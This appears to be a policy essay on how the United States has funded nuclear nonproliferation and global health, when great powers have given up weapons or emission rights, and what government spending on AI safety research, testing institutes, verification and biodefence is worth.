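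Congress cut the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation budget by 8 per cent before inflation between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, from $2.58 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*) to $2.37 billion (House Appropriations Committee). The administration had asked for about $2.3 billion for 2026. For 2027 it requested $2.39 billion, nearly the same amount as Congress provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The same request would raise spending on nuclear warheads from $20.4 billion to $27.4 billion.

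The authorised budget for the Pentagon's CTR programme has fallen further over a longer period. Congress authorised $508 million in 2012. For 2026 it authorised $282.2 million, the amount the administration wanted, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025). An authorisation sets a limit, and a separate bill provides the money. The programme now works in more than 30 countries, so its smaller budget also covers a wider area.

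The largest losses of these two years were in global health, and they began with presidential decisions rather than votes in Congress. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest contributor, giving about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023 combined, most of it voluntarily.

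The administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whose measles campaign in western Africa had grown into the American smallpox programme. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over most of the rest on 1 July. USAID had paid for laboratories, training and disease surveillance in dozens of countries, which helped them detect outbreaks before they spread. Congress had not voted to close the agency, but later in July it cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved.

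An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had ended more quietly. From 2009 it tested animals and people in about 30 countries for unknown viruses that might cause a pandemic, at a cost of roughly $200 million over ten years. Its funding ran out in September 2019, a few months before the world learned of Covid-19. USAID described this as the planned end of a project that had run for two five-year terms. But the search for new viruses has no natural end, so the schedule was an administrative choice. Critics had a better argument for stopping, which was that a catalogue of viruses is little help in predicting which one will infect people next. Nobody has shown that another year of PREDICT would have given warning of Covid-19.

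### Who replaced the money?

If one country stops paying for a global public good, another might find it worthwhile to take over. This has happened less often than simple theory implies, and replacement funding has seldom come from another rich state.

Russia took over part of the bill itself. The clearest success was with chemical weapons. In September 2017, four years after American help was due to stop, the international body that enforces the ban on them confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. This doesn't prove that Russia gave up everything, and Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury the following year. But Russia did finish a large task that it once could not afford, and inspectors could check the result, which they could not do for the storerooms.

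WHO replaced only some of the American money and cut its plans to cover the shortfall. In May 2025 its members reduced the proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. They also raised their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, though they had agreed in principle to higher dues in 2022, before the United States announced its departure. China promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, less than a sixth of what the United States had been giving.

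Other donors were also cutting aid when the United States cut USAID's work. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would reduce its aid to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and France and Germany were reducing theirs. The State Department began negotiating agreements under which recipients would pay more themselves. In December 2025 it promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion for health over five years, and Kenya agreed to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Such agreements cover HIV and malaria as well as outbreaks, so we can't tell from the totals how much surveillance has survived.

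The same government that ended PREDICT partly replaced it. USAID gave the project $2.26 million for six months of emergency work in April 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world. Later that year it started a successor worth up to $100 million over five years, about the same yearly rate as PREDICT. That project focused on reducing the ways known viruses pass from animals to people. A second project, to look for unknown viruses, began in 2021 and closed early after critics warned that collecting them could cause an outbreak.

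Private foundations can act faster than governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acted within days at Vinča, but it supplied at most $5 million for that one site. The Energy Department's 2015 request for Russia alone was more than eighteen times as much.

### Is it sometimes right to stop?

In his order withdrawing the United States from WHO, Trump complained that the country paid too much, since China had three times as many people but contributed nearly 90 per cent less. Leaving might force others to pay, because they have little reason to contribute if the main payer never threatens to stop. But most of the difference came from voluntary gifts, which the United States could have reduced without leaving. Withdrawing also took it out of the system of compulsory dues, where China's free-riding was smallest. On the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, which WHO uses for these dues, China's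 share was about 20 per cent and the American share 22.

Programmes can also outlive their original aims. Congress created CTR for an emergency in four countries and later allowed it to work anywhere. By the 2020s it was supporting biological laboratories and border security in Africa and Southeast Asia. A sceptic could reasonably say the agency was looking for work. A defender could reply that the dangers had moved too, and that its experience destroying Russian chemical weapons was useful when Libya's and Syria's had to be destroyed.

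The most persuasive reason to end a programme is that the recipient can now pay for it. In 2014 the report accompanying Congress's defence bill called securing nuclear weapons and material "a Russian responsibility". Foreign money may even have delayed Russia in taking over the work. American law originally required Russia to maintain its security systems alone by January 2013, but in 2010 GAO thought Russia was unlikely to meet that deadline, and Congress moved it to 2018.

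A government that can afford to pay may still choose not to. Russia can easily afford a better inventory system, but much of the benefit of preventing a theft would go to other countries. Similarly, GAO's interviewees said that managers at individual sites cared less about security than about activities that earned money.

When a programme ends, the payer also loses the information it gained by being on site. American specialists who visited a site could see whether the radiation monitors worked. In 2019 the Energy Department's nuclear agency told Congress that, without even modest cooperation, it could not directly monitor security in Russia or the upkeep of past improvements. The case for keeping a small programme was therefore stronger than the case for continuing to buy Russia's fences. GAO's interviewees suggested training and exchanges between equals, which would cost much less. Even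 these might need American money, because Russian sites often could not pay for their staff to travel.

### Which arrangements lasted

Agreements with expiry dates gave the recipient regular chances to leave. In 2012, Russia could end the CTR agreement by declining to renew it, without breaking it. A permanent agreement would have made leaving more conspicuous, but probably not impossible. In 2016, Russia suspended a research agreement it had signed with the United States in 2013, and the agreement had no effect after that.

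Laws have lasted better than the money to carry them out. Congress's order to find asteroids survived for two decades while NASA fell far behind its deadline. Laws can also end a programme permanently, as the bans on funding for Russia did. A legal duty to a party that can sue seems to protect a programme better. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), part of its budget request for 2026, proposed halting a programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, except for work needed to meet the department's legal obligations to the state of South Carolina. Foreign countries that depend on American protection rarely have such a claim.

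Compulsory dues protect an organisation from a member's yearly budget disputes, but not if the member leaves. When the United States left WHO, it owed about $260 million in dues, which WHO had no practical way to collect. A programme that depends on one government can lose all its funding in a single budget, and dividing the cost among several countries limits that loss. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer, so if any one contributor left, at least 78 per cent of the agreed contributions would remain.

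The results of finished tasks have lasted best, because they leave nothing to renew. The missiles that the United States helped Russia cut up stayed destroyed when relations collapsed. By contrast, some of the surveillance cameras that the United States had bought for Russian nuclear sites were already obsolete by 2014.

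## Does a great power give up an advantage as readily as it pays money?

So far the leading state has mostly paid for protection with money. But some dangers shrink only if states themselves stop doing something, such as developing a weapon or burning coal, which means giving up an advantage rather than spending money.

A government that pays knows the most it can lose. If Cooperative Threat Reduction had failed completely, the United States would have lost a sum tiny compared with its defence budget and remained about as strong relative to Russia. Giving up an advantage may cost nothing at first and can even save money, but if a rival doesn't do the same, the state that held back can fall behind, and the gap can grow for years.

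Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The table shows what the first state gains or loses, in billions of dollars, compared with the outcome in which both build.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state refrains | +10 | −50 |
| First state builds | +5 | 0 |

If both states refrain, each saves the cost of the weapon and faces less danger of war. A state that builds alone gains a military edge but has to pay for the weapon. Each state therefore prefers mutual restraint to building alone, so neither is tempted to cheat. But a state should refrain only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. If the rival refrains with probability p, refraining is worth 10p − 50(1 − p) billion dollars and building is worth 5p billion, so p has to exceed about 91 per cent. If falling behind would cost 100 billion dollars instead of 50 billion,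 the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

Restraint is much easier if the weapon has little use. If being without it costs only 1 billion dollars, a 17 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back is enough to justify restraint. Early warning also helps. If the weapon is valuable, but the first state would notice a rival's programme soon enough to catch up after losing 5 billion dollars, the chance that the rival will hold back has to exceed 50 per cent.

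### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did.

Officials had already concluded that the weapons were nearly useless. In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote in a top-secret summary that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine to a target. Disease takes time to spread, so retaliation in kind would come too late. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have done the killing already. The agents also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

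The judgement is fairly trustworthy because officials made it in secret before the decision, when they had no public to persuade. It wasn't unanimous, though, as someone added by hand that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not agree to limit research to defence. But Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested the review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, and his office recommended the limit.

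The United States may also have gained from discouraging these weapons. The staff thought almost any industrial nation could make them, and they were cheap. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little reason to encourage others to acquire a cheap way of killing whole populations.

Nixon's order gave up biological weapons, which officials thought useless, but let the United States keep its chemical weapons, which they thought useful. The country had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Supporters of keeping them argued that the threat of retaliation would deter a Soviet gas attack, and that if deterrence failed, retaliation would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept the ability to retaliate. It exempted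 tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention had no inspections that could have exposed the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

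The United States did not return to biological weapons, even though its main rival, the Soviet Union, kept its programme. The United States did not know the full extent of that programme, and copying it would not have protected Americans from it. The United States therefore lost little by giving up the weapons, but the world was less safe than if both countries had stopped, because a Soviet smallpox weapon could still have started an epidemic anywhere.

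### Short-range weapons come home

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them. These were artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and about 2,000 of them were in Europe and South Korea. He also removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He didn't wait for a treaty, which could have taken years.

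The ground-launched weapons had lost most of their purpose. The United States had placed them in West Germany to stop a Soviet invasion, but Germany had since reunited and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe. If fired, many of the weapons would now have exploded in Germany or in countries that were becoming friendly. Bush had cancelled their replacements in 1990. He kept the nuclear bombs for aircraft based in Europe, which still had a role in NATO's plans.

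The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and expanded them in January 1992. Both sides gained, because Moscow wanted to bring its weapons home from republics that were breaking away, and Washington feared that somebody might steal them. NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date.

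These promises were politically but not legally binding, and neither side could verify that the other had kept them. The United States estimates that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States has about 200. American restraint has also weakened. In 2023 Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had removed from them.

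### The end of nuclear testing

The 1992 US decision to stop testing nuclear weapons is harder to explain by saying the tests had little value, because the Bush administration still wanted them to check that warheads were safe and reliable. Congress put a nine-month pause on testing into a spending bill. After the pause, the bill would have allowed a few tests until 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. Bush objected but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas.

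By 1992, nuclear testing was worth less to the United States than it had been a few years earlier. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for about eighteen months and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused because it was still developing new warheads, but that work had largely ended by 1992. The United States had also carried out more than 1,000 tests, about half of all those in history, so a worldwide halt would preserve its lead in knowledge.

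Russia had already stopped testing nuclear weapons. China tested one in October 1993, but President Bill Clinton kept extending the American pause, and the United States carried out no explosive tests in the next three decades. In 1999, however, the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made the halt permanent, so the United States kept the option to resume.

That option has become more important. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that two State Department officials accused China in February 2026 of conducting a nuclear test. President Donald Trump had already called for American testing on an equal basis with other countries. If the accusation is correct, the case also shows how hard a test can be to prove, since a small underground explosion can be difficult to distinguish from other tremors.

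### Who disarms first?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

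The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which every country would destroy its bombs first and negotiate controls afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. When the United Nations commission voted in December, ten countries supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

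Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. If the controls had then broken down, American scientists would still have known how to build more bombs, and Soviet scientists would have started from further behind. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no means of discovering the secret programme that the Soviet Union already had.

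The American offer is therefore weak evidence that a great power will give up something it values highly. The United States would have given up its bombs only after controls were in place to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and some of Baruch's critics thought his terms made a Soviet refusal almost certain. The plan's failure is also weak evidence that disarmament was impossible, because neither government could safely go first even if both preferred a world without bombs.

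### What would Kyoto have cost the United States?

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level in 2008–2012. China and India, whose emissions were growing quickly, had no targets. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

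Sunstein compares the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol with American support for the Montreal Protocol. He argues that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much to the United States that it would have gained from making the required cuts alone. But influential studies of Kyoto suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every member complied. Sunstein thinks American officials from both parties saw Kyoto as a bad bargain, whether or not those estimates were right.

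Published estimates of climate damage make this plausible. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan list the losses Sunstein used for 2.5 degrees Celsius of warming.

| Country or region | Expected loss, per cent of GDP | Share of world emissions in 2000, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.45 | 20.6 |
| China | 0.22 | 14.7 |
| European Union | 2.83 | 14.0 |
| Russia | −0.65 (a gain) | 5.7 |
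| India | 4.93 | 5.6 |

If damage fell in proportion to emissions, eliminating all American emissions would have saved the United States about a fifth of 0.45 per cent, or 0.09 per cent of GDP. That is about $12 billion a year, based on a 2006 GDP of roughly $13 trillion. Kyoto would have required a much smaller cut, so the United States would have gained even less from acting alone. The table also fits Europe's greater willingness to join.

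But Orszag and Dinan, then at the Congressional Budget Office, argue that these estimates understate the danger of catastrophe. The underlying model converted the possibility of a 25 per cent fall in world income into a much smaller certain loss. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing a quarter of one's income is an expected loss of 0.25 per cent of income. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, just as they pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim. If American officials had thought about climate change this way, they might have considered Kyoto a better bargain.

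The two economists also see a problem with paying other countries to restrain themselves. Sunstein suggested a worldwide market in emission permits, in which China would get enough permits to make joining attractive and could sell those it did not need. This would make cuts cheaper for the world as a whole, but the United States would send money to China, which would make the bargain worse for Americans on Sunstein's own figures.

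Magraw, who worked in the American government from 1992 to 2001, raises a more basic objection in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong part in the government's climate policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international agreements. Bush reportedly told one of his staff that he would not sign the treaty because "it wouldn't be cool."

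Magraw gives good reason to doubt that officials decided by comparing two totals. But Kyoto's cost also shaped the politics he describes, because coal and oil companies opposed the treaty partly to protect their profits. Sunstein's explanation also accounts better for how widespread the opposition was. In July 1997, before governments had agreed on the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, as Magraw says, but this earlier vote shows that Democrats shared the objection.

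Magraw also points out that American restraint could have made later Chinese restraint more likely, because developing countries had said they would not accept binding targets until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions. That benefit might have been worth far more than the first round of cuts, but nobody could know whether China would follow.

### Do states give up only what they value little?

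The biological and tactical weapons fit this hypothesis well, and so does Kyoto, as a refusal to give up something valuable. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that whatever a state gave up must have been worth little to it. A fair test needs evidence from before the decision of how much the state valued what it gave up, such as the secret summary of 1969 or Bush's cancellation of new short-range missiles in 1990.

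Two kinds of case would count against the hypothesis. If a government gave up something its officials rated highly, without a matching promise from its rival, that would show that governments sometimes accept a real disadvantage. A government might also keep something its own officials considered useless, even though giving it up would have brought a benefit. That would show that something besides value was preventing restraint.

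The testing pause of 1992 comes closest to the first kind, since the president and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. But Congress valued testing less than they did, Russia had already stopped, and the United States could resume testing. The case suggests that a state may also give up something fairly valuable if it can take it back.

States have accepted larger sacrifices by treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of American and Soviet weapons and let each side inspect the results. American officials valued their own missiles, but they valued the removal of the Soviet ones more. The hypothesis therefore applies only to unilateral restraint.

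Even a treaty may not last if the weapon it restricts becomes more valuable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, when it decided that they no longer served its security. It also accused Russia of cheating on the second treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) links Moscow's violations since the 1980s to the wider state of relations. Restraint may therefore be least reliable when tension is high, which is when it matters most.

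### The missing refusals

A list of famous cases of restraint makes restraint look more common than it is, because refusals are celebrated less. Estimating how often a great power gives something up would require a list of every serious proposal that it do so, including those it rejected. The table adds some well-known American refusals to the cases above.

| Year | What the United States could have given up | How officials saw it | What the United States did |
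| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | Its atomic bombs, before controls existed | The world's only nuclear arsenal | Kept them |
| 1950 | Development of the hydrogen bomb | Scientific advisers opposed it, military leaders wanted it | Went ahead |
| 1969 | Biological weapons | Little military use | Gave them up |
| 1969 | Chemical weapons | Useful as a deterrent | Kept them for retaliation |
| 1970 | Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | A way to overcome Soviet defences | Deployed them |
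| 1985 | Nuclear tests, during the Soviet pause | Needed for new warheads | Kept testing |
| 1991 | Ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons | Mostly obsolete | Withdrew them |
| 1992 | Nuclear tests | Still useful, but less needed | Stopped testing |
| 1997 | Anti-personnel landmines | Needed to defend South Korea | Stayed out of the ban |
| 2001 | Emissions above the Kyoto limit | Costly to cut | Rejected the treaty |

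Someone who studied only the decisions of 1969, 1991 and 1992 would find three successes in three attempts. With the refusals included, the United States held back in three cases out of ten. The refusals also provide a comparison, since nobody could tell whether low value mattered from a list made up only of weapons of little use. The United States gave up the things its officials thought least useful and kept most of the rest. Nixon's personal attitude to disarmament doesn't explain the difference, because he deployed missiles with several warheads within a year of renouncing biological weapons.

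Ten well-known cases aren't a random sample, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 30 per cent. It is probably lower, because officials seldom formally propose something they know the president will reject.

The United States also refused to pay for some proposals, including the smallpox proposal of 1958, the asteroid telescopes that nobody built and Nunn's first Soviet aid plan, but each time it agreed to a similar programme within seven years. It later accepted some of the restraints it had refused, including an end to testing and a ban on chemical weapons, but only once the Cold War was ending or over. By contrast, it started paying for smallpox eradication while the rivalry was still intense.

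## Which protections against AI catastrophe could one country buy for everyone?

Governments can buy some protection against AI catastrophe by paying for research on making AI systems safe, independent tests of new systems, technology to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, and defences against cyber and biological attacks that AI makes easier. One country can start on any of these alone, but most of them protect everyone only if others act too. Protection also depends partly on restraint, which great powers seldom show when it means giving up a lot.

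### Safe AI as a public good

The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's types of public good to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It called safe superintelligence that benefits all of humanity a global public good, and divided it into parts. The technical part is working out how to give such a system the right goals and keep it under control, which AI Impacts classed as a single-best-effort good, like asteroid defence.

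The other part is political, because whoever controls the first superintelligence could keep its benefits for one country or a few people within it. Preventing that requires mutual restraint. Fear that a rival will build it first could also start a race in which governments put speed before safety. AI Impacts expected a serious attempt at the technical problem only without such a race. It hoped a shared understanding of the danger might produce a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

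The argument assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, in which case they could apply the safety methods they paid for to their own systems. In 2026 companies lead it, mostly American and Chinese ones, as LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* notes. A government that pays for safety research therefore has to get companies to use the results, including companies in countries it doesn't govern.

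### The adoption problem

A spacecraft that deflects an asteroid protects even people who have never heard of it, but a published AI safety method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it.

Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research produces a method that cuts this to 0.2 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent if nobody uses the method and 1 per cent if all five do. If one developer refuses, the chance is 2.8 per cent, so the research still removes most of the danger.

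But the developer that refuses may also be the most careless. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is 20 per cent, adoption by the other four lowers the total risk only from 26 to 21 per cent, and improving the method for those four would barely lower it further. Safe AI is then a weakest-link good, even though one laboratory's discovery would be enough to supply the method.

How many developers adopt a safety method depends largely on how it affects their business. Companies have their own reasons to use a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably, because it also makes the system easier to sell. But if a method delays a release by six months, a company that skips it gains six months on its competitors. A government that pays for safety research should therefore consider how much money and time a method takes to use, as well as how well it works. Adoption of the ozone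 treaty was likewise helped by cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

Governments may also keep the results from the developers they can't regulate. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would set up a coalition with American allies to work on AI standards. The bill would exclude China from the coalition unless China met certain trade conditions, and would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using the resources of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that works on these standards. One reason for such restrictions is that research that makes AI more reliable could also help a rival's AI industry. But American law can't compel Chinese developers to use a safety method, so the United States has to rely on them having access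 to it and choosing to use it.

### Testing, verification and defence

The other purchases have adoption problems of their own. The table applies the five tests to each kind of protection.

| Protection | Payer's gain exceeds its cost | One state's effort is enough | Others need not change their conduct | Money is what is needed | No rival gains an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
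| Safety research | Probably | To find a method | No, developers must use it | Partly, since some problems may wait on new ideas | Uncertain, since it may improve a rival's AI |
| Independent testing | Probably | For systems the testers can examine | No, developers must give access and fix flaws | Partly, since testers also need authority | Mostly |
| Verification technology | Only if an agreement follows | To build it | No, states must accept checks | Partly | Uncertain, since checks may expose secrets |
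| Cyber defence | Probably | To find flaws | No, users must install fixes | Mostly | Uncertain, since attackers can use the same discoveries |
| Biological defence | Probably | For vaccines, but not for worldwide detection | No, countries must allow monitoring | Mostly | Mostly |

Independent testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in AI systems, ideally before a company releases them. If the company fixes what they find, users everywhere benefit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found. British taxpayers therefore helped make American products safer for the whole world. But the institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on companies to cooperate.

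Verification technology would help governments check whether a country or company was keeping to an agreed limit, for example by showing what the chips in a data centre were being used for without revealing the owner's designs. One country can pay to invent such tools, but they protect nobody until rivals accept a limit and let others check that they are keeping to it. The United States and Russia failed for more than eight years to agree on how to confirm what was stored at Mayak.

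In July 2026 an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Paying for these tools wouldn't commit anyone to slowing down, but it could shorten the time between a political decision and a working agreement. Similarly, when Soviet control of nuclear weapons came into doubt, the Senate had a usable plan because of years of private research.

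Cyber defences are easier to get people to adopt, because anyone who installs a fix protects their own computers. In October 2026 AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. A single discovery could help every country, but it could also help attackers until people installed the fix. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they hurried to protect them.

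Defence against engineered diseases needs worldwide detection as well as vaccines, because an outbreak can start in places without monitoring. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite an estimate that monitoring water and wastewater across the United States for new pathogens would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A worldwide network would need other governments' permission, which the United States might have to pay for.

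The case for biological defence also depends least on forecasts about AI. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, whether or not AI ever helps anyone make a virus.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

A programme that lowered the risk of death for all 340 million Americans by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, roughly the value American agencies use, those lives are worth $340 billion to the United States alone. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death by about 1 in 340,000.

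This method works only for small risks. It implies that each American would pay $1,000, which many could afford, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. It also implies that each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. That would total $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley use the same method for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds an economic model of AI risk alone. Neither paper's main calculation counts foreigners or future generations.

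| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones, main case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger over ten years | 1.85 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people | 1 per cent chance of human extinction |
| Value of a life | $7 million | $10 million |
| Spending | less than $400 billion over ten years | 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years |
| Risk removed | at least 0.1 percentage points | 0.33 percentage points |

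Shulman and Thornley assume that a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, so their package would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. At most $10 billion of the spending is for AI safety and governance, and on their figures this part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

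They chose cautious values for most of these numbers. The least well supported is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, a modest figure but still a guess, which they defend by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They add that if the same reduction cost $1 trillion, the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

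Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that money could remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

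His main result fails a simple check. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 per cent of American GDP for ten years would cost about $46 trillion. The resulting 0.33-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about $11 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending when calculating what people give up.

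If the model counted both over ten years, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety on Jones's main assumptions. Spending would break even if it were two and a half times as effective as he assumes, so this result doesn't show that spending is a mistake. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, their package removes about twenty times as much risk per dollar as Jones's first dollars do, though it also covers other dangers. The two calculations disagree mainly about how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody has measured.

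A third estimate avoids the problem by measuring what society would pay to eliminate the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that this would be worth at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even under some of the lowest estimates of the risk. No government can buy complete safety, so the figure can't be used as a budget.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned Jones's approach in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* Jones had compared AI with Covid-19, but Lashkari pointed out that Covid's deaths and the costs of controlling it were much clearer than they are for AI. He also warned that the wording of survey questions can influence experts' estimates of AI risk. The United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of its GDP even on climate change, whose dangers are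 more predictable.

Lashkari's most useful objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development. Many proposals for reducing the danger would also change how fast companies build AI or what they build, so people would also lose some of AI's benefits or receive them later. This objection applies less to a testing laboratory than to a rule that delays releases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without analyzing what it would gain by doing so. If a superintelligence would often have reason to leave people alone, the risk is smaller and reducing it is worth less.

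### What governments spent in 2026

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. American agencies put the same value on one life, so the centre only has to prevent one American death a year on average to be worth its budget. At this scale, none of the doubts about Jones's model matters much.

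The table compares CAISI's budget with those of the main British programmes. The British figures come mostly from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and cover the package announced in October.

| Programme | Public money |
| --- | --- |
| CAISI | $10 million in fiscal year 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year, plus an additional £120 million |
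| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| UK centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| UK National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

The figure for the institute's yearly budget comes from *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. In July, before the new money, Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, a smaller gap than Mint's figures imply. By either account, a country with a fifth of America's population spends several times as much as America does on testing largely American systems.

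These budgets leave out some relevant spending. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in 2026, including CAISI's share, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Companies also pay for their own safety research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. But part of the British money pays for national rather than global protection, such as defending British hospitals and power stations, which does little to protect those in other countries.

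The American government has money to spend on AI. In July it pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources. He said it was hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more at private companies, and a larger budget would help.

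Money would not solve CAISI's other problems. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, so findings that could have helped every country went only to a few officials. A tenfold budget would produce more tests, but according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

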